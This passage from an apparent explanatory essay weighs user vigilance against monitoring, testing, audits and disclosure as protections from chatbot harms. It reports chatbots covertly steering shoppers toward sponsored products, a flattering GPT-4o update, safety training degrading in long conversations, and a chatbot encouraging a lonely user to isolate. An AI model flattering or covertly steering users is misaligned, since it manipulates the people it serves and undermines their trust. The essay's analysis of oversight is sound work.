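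Only users know what they are trying to do. An outside monitor that sees the gardener choose an expensive kit can't tell whether the chatbot steered him or he just liked it. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's can disempower them even if it is meant to help, but they also stress that deferring to advice isn't harmful in itself. A regulator or a safety filter could also override users' judgement by treating every change of mind as manipulation.

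Monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy, which relying on their vigilance avoids. Sharma and colleagues reduced the intrusion with a tool that gave them summaries instead of the conversations themselves, although software still had to process what users had written. The privacy rules also limited them to one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow a person whose beliefs changed over weeks. A company could detect more of that kind of harm by linking each user's conversations, but it would then hold a detailed record of people's private lives.

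These arguments are good reasons to listen to users and leave them free to choose, but weaker reasons to rely on them as the last safeguard. The faults in Claude were discovered only after weeks in which many people received worse answers. Knowing their own aims also doesn't help users much if the chatbot has an aim they can't see.

### Protections that don't wait for a complaint

Before release, providers can test chatbots in long conversations, where several of the problems appear, including the loss of accuracy as facts accumulate. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges, according to 404 Media. Tests that use only single questions would miss this degradation.

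The tests also have to be large. If a serious problem appears in one conversation in 1,000, a provider that runs 500 realistic conversations has a 61% chance of never seeing it. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the provider needs about 3,000. Simulated users make it affordable to run that many, but they may not behave like frightened or lonely people.

Testing should therefore continue after release. Sharma and colleagues applied their classifier to a year of rated conversations and found that the rate of disempowerment potential increased but remained below 10%. They couldn't establish why, and the people who gave ratings may have changed. A provider could still investigate such a rise, which the thumbs-up rate would not have revealed.

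There is less evidence for telling users when the model changes. Putting the model's name on each reply and publishing a dated list of updates would help users and outside testers work out whether a problem began with a change. The list should include updates that keep the old name, like the one that made GPT-4o flattering. Announcements will cause some false alarms, because people who know about an update may blame it for ordinary bad replies. That seems acceptable, since the provider can compare those complaints with its own tests.

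Independent auditors can examine what users never see, such as the instructions a business has given its chatbot. They can also measure steering by analyzing what the chatbot writes. In the e-book experiment, an auditor could have found that the persuasive chatbot wrote more about sponsored books than the others, even if no shopper had noticed. Adam's Law will require independent audits every two years, with summaries sent to the state's attorney general. But the first audits aren't due until 2029, and operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. It is too early to know whether these audits will find much.

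Of these protections, disclosing the chatbot's aims has the best experimental support, since it roughly halved the chatbot's influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They propose following the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor and explain how any personal data are used for targeting. Those rules don't cover chatbots, but a similar rule could require a business to declare what it has told its chatbot to achieve. Auditors could then compare the declaration with the actual instructions. About half the influence would remain, so disclosure would not be enough for aims that could seriously harm people.

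### Dividing the responsibility

Leaving a risk to users is reasonable when they can see the evidence, have a reason to object and can easily undo the damage. The gardener can decide whether a gushing tone bothers him. If he plants his tomatoes in April and they die, he loses only a few seedlings, so a reminder to check the date may be enough, but it would be poor protection against a wrong dose of medicine.

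The promotion of the raised-bed kit is different, because the gardener can't see the shop's instructions to the chatbot. The shop knows its own aim and can easily disclose it, so the shop should have the duty to do so. If a chatbot encourages a lonely person to trust nobody else, that person may be grateful and give it a thumbs-up. The operator itself then has to look for the harm, and someone independent has to check that it does.
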